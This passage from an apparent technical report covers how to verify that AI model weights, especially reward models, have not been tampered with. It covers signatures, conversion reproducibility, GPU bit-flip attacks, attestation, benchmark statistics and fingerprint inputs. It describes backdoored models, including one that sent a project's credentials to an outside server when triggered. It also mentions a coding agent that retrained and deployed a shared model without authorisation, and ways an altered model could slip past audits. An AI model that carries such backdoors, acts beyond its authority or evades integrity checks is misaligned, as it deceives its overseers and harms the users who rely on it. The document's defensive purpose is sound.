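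### From a hash to a signature

A published hash is useful only if the reader can trust the page that displays it. An intruder who can replace a model on a server can often replace the hash beside it too. With digital signatures, the reader needs to trust only one key, which can cover every model a publisher releases.

The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and distributes the public one. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sharif specifies, the private key is a large number $d$ and the public key is $K = dG$. Here $G$ is an agreed point on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with its own rule for addition, and $dG$ is the sum of $d$ copies of $G$. Computing $K$ from $d$ is quick, but no publicly known method makes it feasible for an ordinary computer to recover $d$ from $K$.

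To sign a file whose hash, read as a number, is $z$, the publisher picks a fresh random number $k$ and computes the point $kG$. The first coordinate of that point gives $r$, and the second part of the signature is

$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the number of steps after which multiples of $G$ repeat. The user hashes the file that arrived, which gives $z$ again, and computes the point $s^{-1}(zG + rK)$. Since $K = dG$, this equals $s^{-1}(z+rd)G$, which is $kG$, and its first coordinate matches $r$. If anybody has changed a bit of the file, the user's $z$ is different, the calculation leads to a different point and the check fails.

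Sharif points out that a quantum computer could break this scheme and plans to add signature algorithms that resist quantum attacks. Publishers would then have to sign existing models again.

### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore

A model usually consists of several files. Large models spread their weights over more than one file, and they also need a configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for signing all of these together, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

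The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, writes the names and hashes into a list called the manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. To verify the model, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hash of each file. If someone alters a weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest to match invalidates the signature.

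Publishers can sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, their company's certificate system or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore lets them sign without having to protect long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training workflow proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. A certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record whose entries can't be deleted. The publisher uploads the certificate with the model, along with proof that the log contains the entry, and users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The log is a Merkle tree, so that proof needs only about 30 hashes even with a billion entries.

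When users verify a Sigstore signature, they specify whose identity they expect. This step is essential because anyone can sign a tampered model under their own name and produce a valid signature.

### How many models carry a signature

Nobody seems to have published current figures for the share of public models that are signed or how often users verify the signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three software registries, but it predates the OpenSSF format. Current evidence comes from individual publishers and related fields.

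NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a badge on signed models, and users can verify them with OpenSSF's free tool. OpenSSF also ran an experiment with the model hub Kaggle, in which the hub restricted who could sign for an organisation and OpenSSF logged every signature. Users could verify a model in an online notebook or on their own machines. Both efforts are small compared with the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face.

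*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, the recorded changes that make up a software project, and found that 17.59% were signed. Only 0.02% of those signatures belonged to the family that includes Sigstore's. Signing commits has been possible for far longer than signing models in a standard format, so a low rate for models would not be surprising. The figure also doesn't measure how often anyone checks the signatures, and a signature protects nobody until someone does. Companies that download open models rarely record how they alter them afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

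In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security reports that it advises them to use signatures to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without changing its performance on tasks. If a model has no signature, companies should record its integrity as an open risk. They can still hash the files on arrival, which will expose later changes but not earlier ones.

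The two companies have since worked on evaluating models' behaviour as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluation tools developed with Microsoft and other partners.

### Edits made before signing

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed these exact bytes. If somebody alters the weights before they are signed, the signature covers the altered version and every user's check succeeds.

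Sigstore's developers would like training software to sign a model automatically whenever a developer saves it. This would make later changes to the file detectable, but the software would also sign the result of an unauthorised retraining run. The coding agent in Irregular's experiment, which retrained a shared model and deployed the result, might have obtained a signature this way. A publisher can prevent this by requiring two signatures. The training workflow signs the model it produces, and a separate release key is used to sign it only after two people have approved its hash. Neither an agent nor a single employee should be able to use the release key alone.

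People with legitimate access are an established concern in weight security. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from a general catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 attack methods, and RAND expects that an organisation can phase them in within six to twelve months. An organisation that adopts such a framework mainly to prevent theft should also restrict and log write access to the weights.

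Approval is worth more when the approvers can check how the file was made. Software developers do this with reproducible builds, in which independent people rebuild a program from its source and compare the bytes. In Debian, a free operating system, over 96% of packages for one common platform pass this test, according to Liu and Tsai. A full training run is too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, and it gives identical weights only if the software fixes the order of every operation. Repeating a short stretch between two saved checkpoints costs much less and can expose an edit made within that stretch. Choosing the stretches at random makes it hard for someone tampering with the model to know which ones will go unchecked.

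Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to the deployed model. The record for the weights contains the hash of the training data record, and the records for converted copies and deployments are linked in the same way. Anyone who later changes an early record breaks every link after it. The proposal is one author's draft, not an adopted standard. A valid chain can still start with bad training data, so somebody has to inspect the data. Inspecting the finished weights cannot fully replace this, because some backdoors provably escape every efficient test.

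### Stolen keys and replaced references

Someone who steals a private key can sign an altered model in the publisher's name. Sharif proposes keeping a root key in tamper-resistant hardware for years and using it to authorise other keys that last for months or weeks. If one of these shorter-lived keys is stolen, the publisher can revoke and replace it. Sigstore has no lasting key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the right account or training workflow can still obtain a certificate.

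Sigstore's protection against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name is its transparency log, which records the signature but doesn't prevent it. This protection works only if the company compares log entries under its identity with its list of approved releases. An automated daily comparison reveals an unexpected entry within a day. Users can protect themselves from unlogged signatures by requiring proof of logging.

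The reference on the user's side can also be wrong. NVIDIA's instructions have users download the model, the signature and the public certificate from NVIDIA's own services. An intruder who controlled all three could supply forgeries that match one another. Users can guard against this by saving the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping it under the control of people who do not run the model server. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool itself, since an altered tool could report any file as valid.

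A signature on an old reward model stays valid after the publisher finds a fault in the model and releases a new version. If a service loads the old version, either by mistake or because someone swapped it in, the signature check still passes. A training job should therefore specify the hash of the version its team approved and reject any other version, even one the publisher signed.

### Files outside the manifest

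A model's output depends on more than its weights. A template arranges the prompt and response before the tokenizer splits them into tokens, and a configuration file sets how the software uses the weights. A change to either can shift a reward model's scores while every weight stays the same. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often sign only some of the files and keep editing templates and metadata afterwards. Signing the whole bundle, including the code around the model, and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack in that study completely.

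Adapters, the files that hold a LoRA update, are easy to leave out of a check because they often arrive separately. The base weights then pass the check even though the adapter has changed the model that runs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for measuring both the base model and the adapter and binding the two together. A publisher can bind them by listing both in one signed manifest, which also prevents anyone from combining a genuine adapter with the wrong base model. A reward model's scalar head also needs to be measured and bound to the base model if it is stored in a separate file.

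### Converted copies

Many people run only a smaller, lower-precision copy of the file that the developer signed. Someone else often makes this copy. That person can and should sign it, but the signature proves only who made the copy, not that it is a faithful conversion of the original.

Repeating the conversion and comparing the results settles this for ordinary rounding. Popular 4-bit formats are more complicated because they store the weights in small blocks and search for the best scale for each block. Liu and Tsai ran the same search on two kinds of processor and got different bytes in three of the four formats they tried. The cause was a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Fixing the setting made all four formats identical on both machines. A standard measure of text prediction worsened by 0.06%,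 within the measurement error.

The setting helps only people who know which one the publisher used. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running models on your own computer. None contained a detailed enough record for an outsider to repeat the process its publisher used to make the files. For 148 of them, the original weights and the other data needed were available in principle, and only the record of the software and its settings was missing.

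The files can often be reproduced once someone works out the undocumented settings. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight converted files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. The published descriptions were enough to recreate one. After they worked out the compiler setting and the precision chosen for each matrix, seven matched bit for bit. The eighth came from an older version of the software and never matched. They also couldn't exactly reproduce the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. Their version differed slightly from the published one, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file itself and include its hash in the signed record.

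An exact comparison between the copy and a fresh conversion would catch edits that a check allowing small differences can miss. Sharif proposes maximum error levels for each layer, which would catch a crude alteration. Liu and Tsai tested this kind of tolerance using thresholds on three statistics. In their model, random edits to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or some 2 million edits, could pass as ordinary differences between machines. A small targeted edit stayed below all three thresholds and changed the model's next word on two of the three prompts they tried.

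Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts a model sign a list of all the inputs and settings. Independent volunteers can then repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log, so ordinary users only need to look up whether the hashes matched. This can reveal tampering during conversion, but not a model that somebody designed to become harmful when converted honestly, because repeating the conversion produces the same harmful file. Teams should therefore run their safety and accuracy tests on the converted copy they will use.

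### From the download to the running model

If a team verifies a model only when it downloads it and then loads it three months later, it can't tell whether the file changed in between. Verifying at every load solves this, ideally by hashing the same bytes the program reads into memory, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and its use. Verification must also come before the software interprets the file, because some models still come in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code on loading, and that code could disable a later check.

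Weights can also change in memory. Stray electrical faults occasionally flip a bit, and researchers have shown that an attacker can cause such flips on purpose. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack called GPUHammer, in which one user of a shared graphics processor can corrupt another user's data. A single flipped bit could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Anyone using the model would notice a drop that large, but they might not notice the effect of a flip in a less important bit. The file on disk stays intact in both cases, so verifying it again would not detect the change.

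The first defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that usually let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommends enabling it against GPUHammer. The Toronto researchers measured a slowdown of up to 10% on machine learning tasks with it enabled, and warned that future attacks with more flips might overwhelm the correction. Not sharing the processor with strangers removes the route this attack uses.

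Periodic re-hashing catches changes to the weights that the memory fails to correct. The server hashes the weights in memory right after a verified load and repeats the calculation on a schedule. It can't reuse the file's hash, because loading often rearranges the weights. Re-hashing suits a reward model well because its weights stay fixed during a training run. If the check runs hourly, an alteration can affect up to an hour of training, and the team can return to the last policy saved before a successful check. Somebody who alters the weights and restores them between two checks would escape detection, so some checks should come at random times.

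A dishonest or compromised server could report the expected hash even if it has loaded different weights. This matters most to a team that only receives scores from a service. Sharif's draft would have the service sign each output together with the hash of the deployed weights, which creates a record but still depends on the server's honesty. Hardware attestation provides independent evidence. The processor measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. The server's operator is not supposed to be able to extract that key.

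Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how the security company OPAQUE uses attestation to control who can decrypt a model. A server requests a single-use challenge from a separate key service. The server's processor then signs a statement containing the challenge and a measurement of the running program. The key service checks the signature, the certificates and the freshness of the statement, and releases the decryption key only if everything matches the conditions the model's developer approved. OPAQUE designed this exchange to keep weights secret, but it can also protect their integrity if the measured program refuses to load weights whose hash differs from the approved one.

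OPAQUE ran the exchange on real AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware, but the public test suite uses synthetic evidence. A team that passes all 91 checks has therefore tested the program's logic and still has to test its own machines. Attestation also fails if somebody extracts the signing key from a chip, because they can then forge statements that look genuine. Researchers have demonstrated such physical attacks. Operators can reduce the risk by controlling physical access and revoking suspect keys. The measurement is taken at launch, so a server that stays up for weeks also needs the periodic re-hashing, performed by the program that the processor measured.

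## What standard benchmarks can and cannot reveal

Comparing file hashes doesn't help a team that only receives scores from a service, because it has no file to hash, or a team that has just installed a new version, because it expects the hash to differ. Both usually turn to a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, built to rank models by quality. Whether a benchmark also reveals a small change depends on how many questions the change affects and whether the team compares total scores or individual answers.

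### How a reward model benchmark works

The simplest benchmark consists of pairs of responses, one known to be better. The reward model scores both, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, had 2,985 prompts. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best models on RewardBench had begun to produce worse policies than models that scored slightly lower. That paper introduced a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with 18,593 prompts.

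*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. The benchmark is still in regular use. For example, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* on it and four other benchmarks.

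The table shows the scores in the six domains for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of more than 100 reward models that Malik and colleagues evaluated. The margins are calculated from the number of prompts, as if every domain were a plain accuracy test.

| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Prompts | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | a response without factual errors | 475 | 84.6 | ±3.2 |
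| Precise instruction following | a response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 160 | 66.3 | ±7.3 |
| Math | a correct solution | 183 | 77.6 | ±6.0 |
| Safety | a suitable reply to a possibly harmful request | 450 | 96.7 | ±1.7 |
| Focus | a response that stays on the question | 495 | 98.4 | ±1.1 |
| Ties | all right answers above all wrong ones, without a strong favourite among the right ones | 102 | 81.2 | ±7.6 |

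The final score, 84.1 for this model, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each prompt in a small domain counts more. An instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt. The small domains widen the final score's margin to about 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 if every prompt counted equally.

A benchmark score predicts some uses of a reward model better than others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to a range of questions, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with the benchmark score (0.87). They also trained policies with 17 reward models. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies if they descended from the same base model as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Otherwise, even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.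 A team therefore can't tell whether a change to its reward model will harm the policy just by checking whether the benchmark score dropped.

### How large a change shows up in the total

If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 2,000 pairs and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points. This margin describes how much the measured accuracy would vary between samples of 2,000 pairs from the same source.

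Suppose a team tests the approved model on one set of 2,000 pairs and the current model on another. Both results vary by chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, accuracy has to fall by about 2.8 points, which is about 56 more wrong answers, for the team to have an 80% chance of noticing. If the change causes only 20 more wrong answers, that chance is about 18%.

A larger benchmark reduces the margin of error only slowly, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. With PPE's 18,593 prompts and the same accuracy, the margin would still be 0.4 points.

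Using the same pairs both times removes the variation between samples. If the scores also have no run-to-run noise, any difference in the total proves that something has changed. But teams often compare their own result with a published figure obtained with different software or a different prompt template. Either could explain a difference of half a point, so they have good reason to dismiss it. A changed model can also get the same total if its gains and losses cancel.

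### Changes that a benchmark catches

Standard benchmarks can easily detect broad damage. Fifty questions on school mathematics would have revealed the random noise that Altaf added to a model's weights. Bad training data can be nearly as easy to detect. Altaf trained one model on correct preference labels and another with half of the labels swapped. A test with 400 pairs would distinguish the two models about 98% of the time.

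Careless fine-tuning may improve some abilities at the expense of others, so the team should save the score for each domain. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on different collections of preference data, one collection helped most with safety and focus, while another helped most with factuality. Loading the wrong collection could therefore change the scores in individual domains while barely changing their average.

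A general bias can also hide in an average. RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. On its easy questions the right answer has the more elaborate style, and on its hard questions the wrong answer does. A reward model that favours long, heavily formatted answers does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for several models:

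| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Average over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The first model does worse than guessing on the hard questions, but a mediocre model without any bias could have the same average of 67.6. To check whether an update introduced a preference for elaborate answers, one would look at the gap between the easy and hard scores.

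Benchmarks miss even broad damage if they test the wrong ability. A test of knowledge, mathematics and programming would have missed the harmful change that Chen and colleagues made, so the benchmark has to include safety questions. The format of the questions also matters. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by pushing a model's hidden states in a chosen direction while it ran. Multiple-choice tests could miss the resulting damage to the model's written answers, so a reward model that writes out its reasoning also needs a test that grades the writing.

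A benchmark score can fall even when the weights have not changed. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that uses rubrics, checklists and small programs to judge a response. Editing one of those files can change the verdict without changing any weights. Chen, Jiang and colleagues freeze the files before each evaluation, and a team that does the same can rule out this cause.

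### Changes that affect few prompts

Suppose a change affects a fraction $q$ of prompts. The chance that a random sample of $n$ prompts contains at least one affected prompt is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, the team needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

A change that affects one prompt in 10,000 would affect about 30,000 prompts. A random sample the size of RewardBench 2 would have a 17% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample the size of PPE would have an 84% chance.

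Even then, the total score would not reveal the change, because one wrong answer among 30,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.003 percentage points. Detecting the change requires comparing that particular answer with a record of how the approved model scored the same prompt.

Such a record also makes large samples practical. An accuracy test requires judgements of which response is better, and collecting 30,000 reliable ones is expensive. Comparing a model with its reference copy requires no judgements, because the test only checks whether the two give the same scores. The team can use any prompts and responses, including those its training runs have already produced.

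Knowing which subject is affected helps even more. If all the affected prompts concern medicine, and medical questions make up 1% of the traffic, then one medical question in 100 is affected. A sample of 300 medical questions gives the same 95% chance as 30,000 prompts drawn at random from all traffic. A team can therefore sample separately from the subjects where an altered reward model would do the most harm. This doesn't work for a backdoor whose trigger is a phrase that nobody types by accident, because $q$ is then practically zero in every subject.

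### Comparing item by item

Suppose a team has saved the reference copy's verdict on each of 2,000 pairs. When the team reruns the reference copy, noise flips about four verdicts per run, nearly all on pairs with almost equal scores. The team raises an alarm at ten or more flips. If flips occur independently, this threshold produces a false alarm in 0.8% of checks.

Suppose someone then changes the weights and ten more verdicts flip. Those ten alone reach the threshold, so the team raises an alarm almost every time. Overall accuracy is much less useful for detecting the change, because even if all ten verdicts became wrong, it would fall by only half a percentage point, well within the margin.

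Saving the scores themselves reveals more. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.02, the run-to-run change in the gap between two responses' scores has a standard deviation of 0.04. An alarm that goes off when any gap moves by more than 0.18 then has about a 1% chance of a false alarm across all 2,000 pairs. If a single pair's gap has moved by 0.3, the alarm catches it more than 99% of the time, whether or not the verdict flips.

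| What the team compares | False-alarm rate | What it detects in 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Totals on two different sets of pairs | 5% | a net loss of about 56 right answers, 80% of the time |
| Verdicts on the same pairs | 0.8% | 10 extra flips in any direction, almost every time |
| Score gaps on the same pairs | 1% | one gap that moves by 0.3, over 99% of the time |

Averaging the gap differences can reveal changes too small to see in any one pair. If the noise is independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.0009, so a shift of 0.004 in every gap is easy to detect. The average can also help detect targeted changes, because they seldom affect only their targets. An edit to a scalar head, for instance, also changes the scores of responses with similar hidden states, and some of those responses may be among the saved pairs.

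A more sensitive test also detects more differences that a change in the weights didn't cause. New server software or a different type of processor can shift many scores slightly. Auditors can rule out these causes by running the reference copy on the same server as the suspect model instead of relying on earlier scores.

Someone who knows which pairs the team has saved can check an altered model against them before putting it in place. Everyone can see the questions in public benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less well for outside developers' models than for models Malik's team had trained, a sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version. A team can keep its own pairs private and replace some of them regularly, scoring each new pair with the reference copy first.

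### Reward Auditor and shifts in confidence

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turns paired comparison into a formal test of whether a reward model's judgement holds up under superficial changes to its input, such as typing errors in the prompt. It measures the model's confidence in each pair, defined as the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response is preferred. Unlike accuracy, this measure also captures a drop in confidence that doesn't change which response the model prefers.

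For each of $N$ pairs, the test takes the confidence $M_i$ on the original text, the confidence $M'_i$ on the disturbed text and the difference $\Delta_i = M_i - M'_i$. From the mean $\bar{\Delta}$ and standard deviation $s_\Delta$ of the differences it calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad e = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

$t$ shows whether the average drop is larger than chance would explain, and the effect size $e$ shows how large that drop is compared with the spread. A disturbance with no effect would produce positive and negative differences equally often, so the test flips the signs of the differences at random, recalculates $t$ and repeats this $B$ times to see which values chance would produce. If $c$ of these values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. For example, with 999 repetitions and nine such values, the p-value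 is 0.01. The method does not assume that the differences follow a normal distribution.

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 reward models and ten kinds of disturbance. Five altered the prompt, such as by adding a stray web link, and five altered the responses, such as by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. At a 5% false-alarm rate per test, ten tests on a sound model would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The researchers therefore adjusted the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. A team that checks six benchmark domains separately needs a similar correction.

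On RM-Bench's chat questions, roughly four in five models lost confidence significantly under at least one disturbance. Synonyms and translation did the most harm. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public model *Rufus-Air* used for its rewards, withstood all five changes to the prompt but lost confidence significantly under synonyms (effect size 0.35) and translation (0.44).

To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers took five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. They used each one to train one policy on clean text and another on disturbed text, and GPT-4o judged which policy gave better answers. The worse a reward model had done, the more the disturbances degraded its policy's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.88. That figure probably overstates the relationship for reward models in general, because the ten models came from the two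 ends of the scale.

Reward Auditor tests robustness by comparing one unchanged model's outputs on two versions of a text. It does not look for tampering, but the same calculation can compare two models on the same text, with $M_i$ from the reference copy and $M'_i$ from the suspect model. It would then be a good test for a broad loss of confidence.

The test would be poor at detecting a narrow change because it relies on an average. Suppose noise moves each confidence by about 0.01, and an alteration lowers the confidence in three of 2,000 pairs by 0.3. Then $t$ is about 1.3, below the 1.64 threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Yet each of the three drops is 30 times the size of the noise and would be obvious to anyone looking at the largest differences. The test also detects only drops, so it would miss an alteration that made the model more confident. An auditor who adapts it should test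 in both directions and examine the largest differences as well as the average.

### A backdoored model that passed its test

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes a test of what ordinary evaluation can detect. Abliterated models are models that have been edited so that they no longer refuse requests. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names.

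ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and ran it inside a coding agent. The altered model handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly and carried out the hidden instruction on all 50 requests that contained the trigger. In a demonstration, it sent a project's login credentials to an outside server. Smaller versions with 1.5 billion weights got 99% to 100% of ordinary requests right. Rando and Tramèr's backdoored reward models had also matched clean models on ordinary pairs.

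ProjectDiscovery concludes that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. This is fair for a team that runs only accuracy tests. But the trial was small, and 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. It also graded each answer only as right or wrong and did not compare the model's output probabilities with the original's, so a finer comparison on ordinary requests might have revealed a difference.

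Hidden behaviour is also hard to find by questioning the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who did not know what to look for could not reliably tell models with a narrowly triggered behaviour from unaltered ones. Checks of the training data, however, did find suspicious examples.

Comparing hashes with Alibaba's published files would immediately show that ProjectDiscovery's model was different. This check doesn't help people who download a modified model on purpose, because they expect a mismatch. They can start from the verified original and modify it themselves, or accept only versions signed by somebody they trust. Limiting the damage an undetected backdoor could do also helps. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to surround open models with controls they can update quickly, such as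 access restrictions and checks on outputs. A coding agent that couldn't read credentials or contact unknown servers could not have leaked anything in this trial, with or without the trigger.

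## Comparing outputs on inputs chosen for sensitivity

A team that keeps the reference copy of a model can calculate what the running copy should output for any input, so it can choose which inputs to test, even if the service running the model reveals only outputs. For most inputs, a small change to the weights has little effect on the output, and run-to-run noise hides small effects. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but testing inputs that are more sensitive to the change usually takes far less work.

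### Where run-to-run noise comes from

Computers round after every addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The main cause of the noise is batching. A server groups requests that arrive together, and its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A request that shares a batch with thirty others can therefore get a slightly different answer than it would alone. The difference looks random to users because they can't see each other's requests. Many engineers blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order.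 Parallel cores alone can't explain the noise, since Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit each time.

Batch-invariant kernels remedy this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that without them, a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though it always picked the most probable token. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the kernels produced a single answer, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues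 object that these kernels slow down all requests, including those that don't need determinism, and propose a different method.

With batch-invariant kernels, scores can still differ between GPU types and software versions. A team that uses the same GPU type and software version as the service can require the service's scores to equal its own bit for bit. It then needs to run each input only once, and a mismatch means that the weights, settings or hardware differ. The team should also use the deterministic mode for ordinary requests, because using it only for checks would reveal which requests are checks.

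### How many runs a small shift needs

If the team can't run the model deterministically, it has to measure the model's noise. It can take a few hundred responses from real training runs and score each one at least 30 times with the reference copy, at different hours and server loads and on every type of GPU that the service may use. It should calculate the standard deviation separately for each response, because some inputs are noisier than others. Noise is usually small in a reward model with a scalar head, which processes each response once and samples nothing. It can be larger in a reward model that writes out its reasoning, because one different token can change everything that follows.

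Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation σ of 0.002, and a weight perturbation has raised the score by δ = 0.001. To detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, the team has to score the response $n$ times with each copy:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.84 \times 4 \approx 63$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the shift quadruples the number of runs needed to about 250. Detecting a shift of 0.01 takes only one run on each side.

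These figures are for a single response chosen in advance. A team that tests 100 responses and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% needs a stricter threshold for each response, which raises the number of runs to about 150 per response on each side.

Averaging over more runs doesn't remove a constant offset, such as one caused by a different type of GPU. It only makes this harmless difference look more significant, so the team should run the reference copy on rented hardware of the same type the service uses.

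Rounding the reported score can also hide a shift. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0156 apart, so a service that reports scores in bfloat16 may return the same number 63 times before the change and 63 times after. A shift of 0.001 would change the reported score for only about one response in 16, each by a full step. Reporting scores in 32 bits or testing many different responses avoids this problem.

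### Sensitive samples

If the team finds an input whose score shifts ten times as far, the number of runs falls by a factor of 100. Such an input is called a fingerprint input. The idea dates from research on image classifiers. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud service and later wants to check it through ordinary queries. They approximated the change in each output as the product of the weight perturbation and the output's gradient with respect to the weights. The customer doesn't know the perturbation, so they looked for images $x$ with the largest possible gradient:

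$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2$$

Here $f$ is the list of outputs, $W$ is the weights, and the norm squares and sums all the entries of the gradient. The search starts from a natural image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise $S$, stopping before the image looks unusual.

A single image can't reveal changes to every weight, because if a neuron outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights that carry its output onwards don't affect the result. He et al. therefore picked sets of images that together activated as many neurons as possible. They examined one layer of a face recognition model, where ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons.

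The method detected several kinds of tampering. With only the top label visible, one fingerprint image detected a backdoor in the face recognition model 94.1% of the time, and three detected it every time. In a traffic sign classifier altered to misread stop signs, two fingerprint images detected the change almost every time, compared with 10.6% of the time for two ordinary images. More detailed outputs also improved detection. A single fingerprint image detected a compressed model in half of the trials when only the top label was visible, and in all of them when the top three were.

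There were no false alarms, because the classifiers always gave the same output for the same input. A language model's output varies when it runs on a busy server, and the model usually also picks its tokens at random.

### Why large gradients reveal small changes

For a model that outputs probabilities, the KL divergence between the reference copy and the running copy measures how easily samples can tell them apart. Let the reference weights be θ and the running weights θ + Δ, and write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the reference copy gives to token $y$ after a certain prompt. A Taylor expansion gives

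$$\log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y) \approx \log p_\theta(y) + \Delta^{\top}\nabla \log p_\theta(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y)\,\Delta$$

The divergence is the average of $\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y)$, weighted by $p_\theta(y)$. The first-order term drops out of this average. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, it averages to the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The second derivative splits into two parts:

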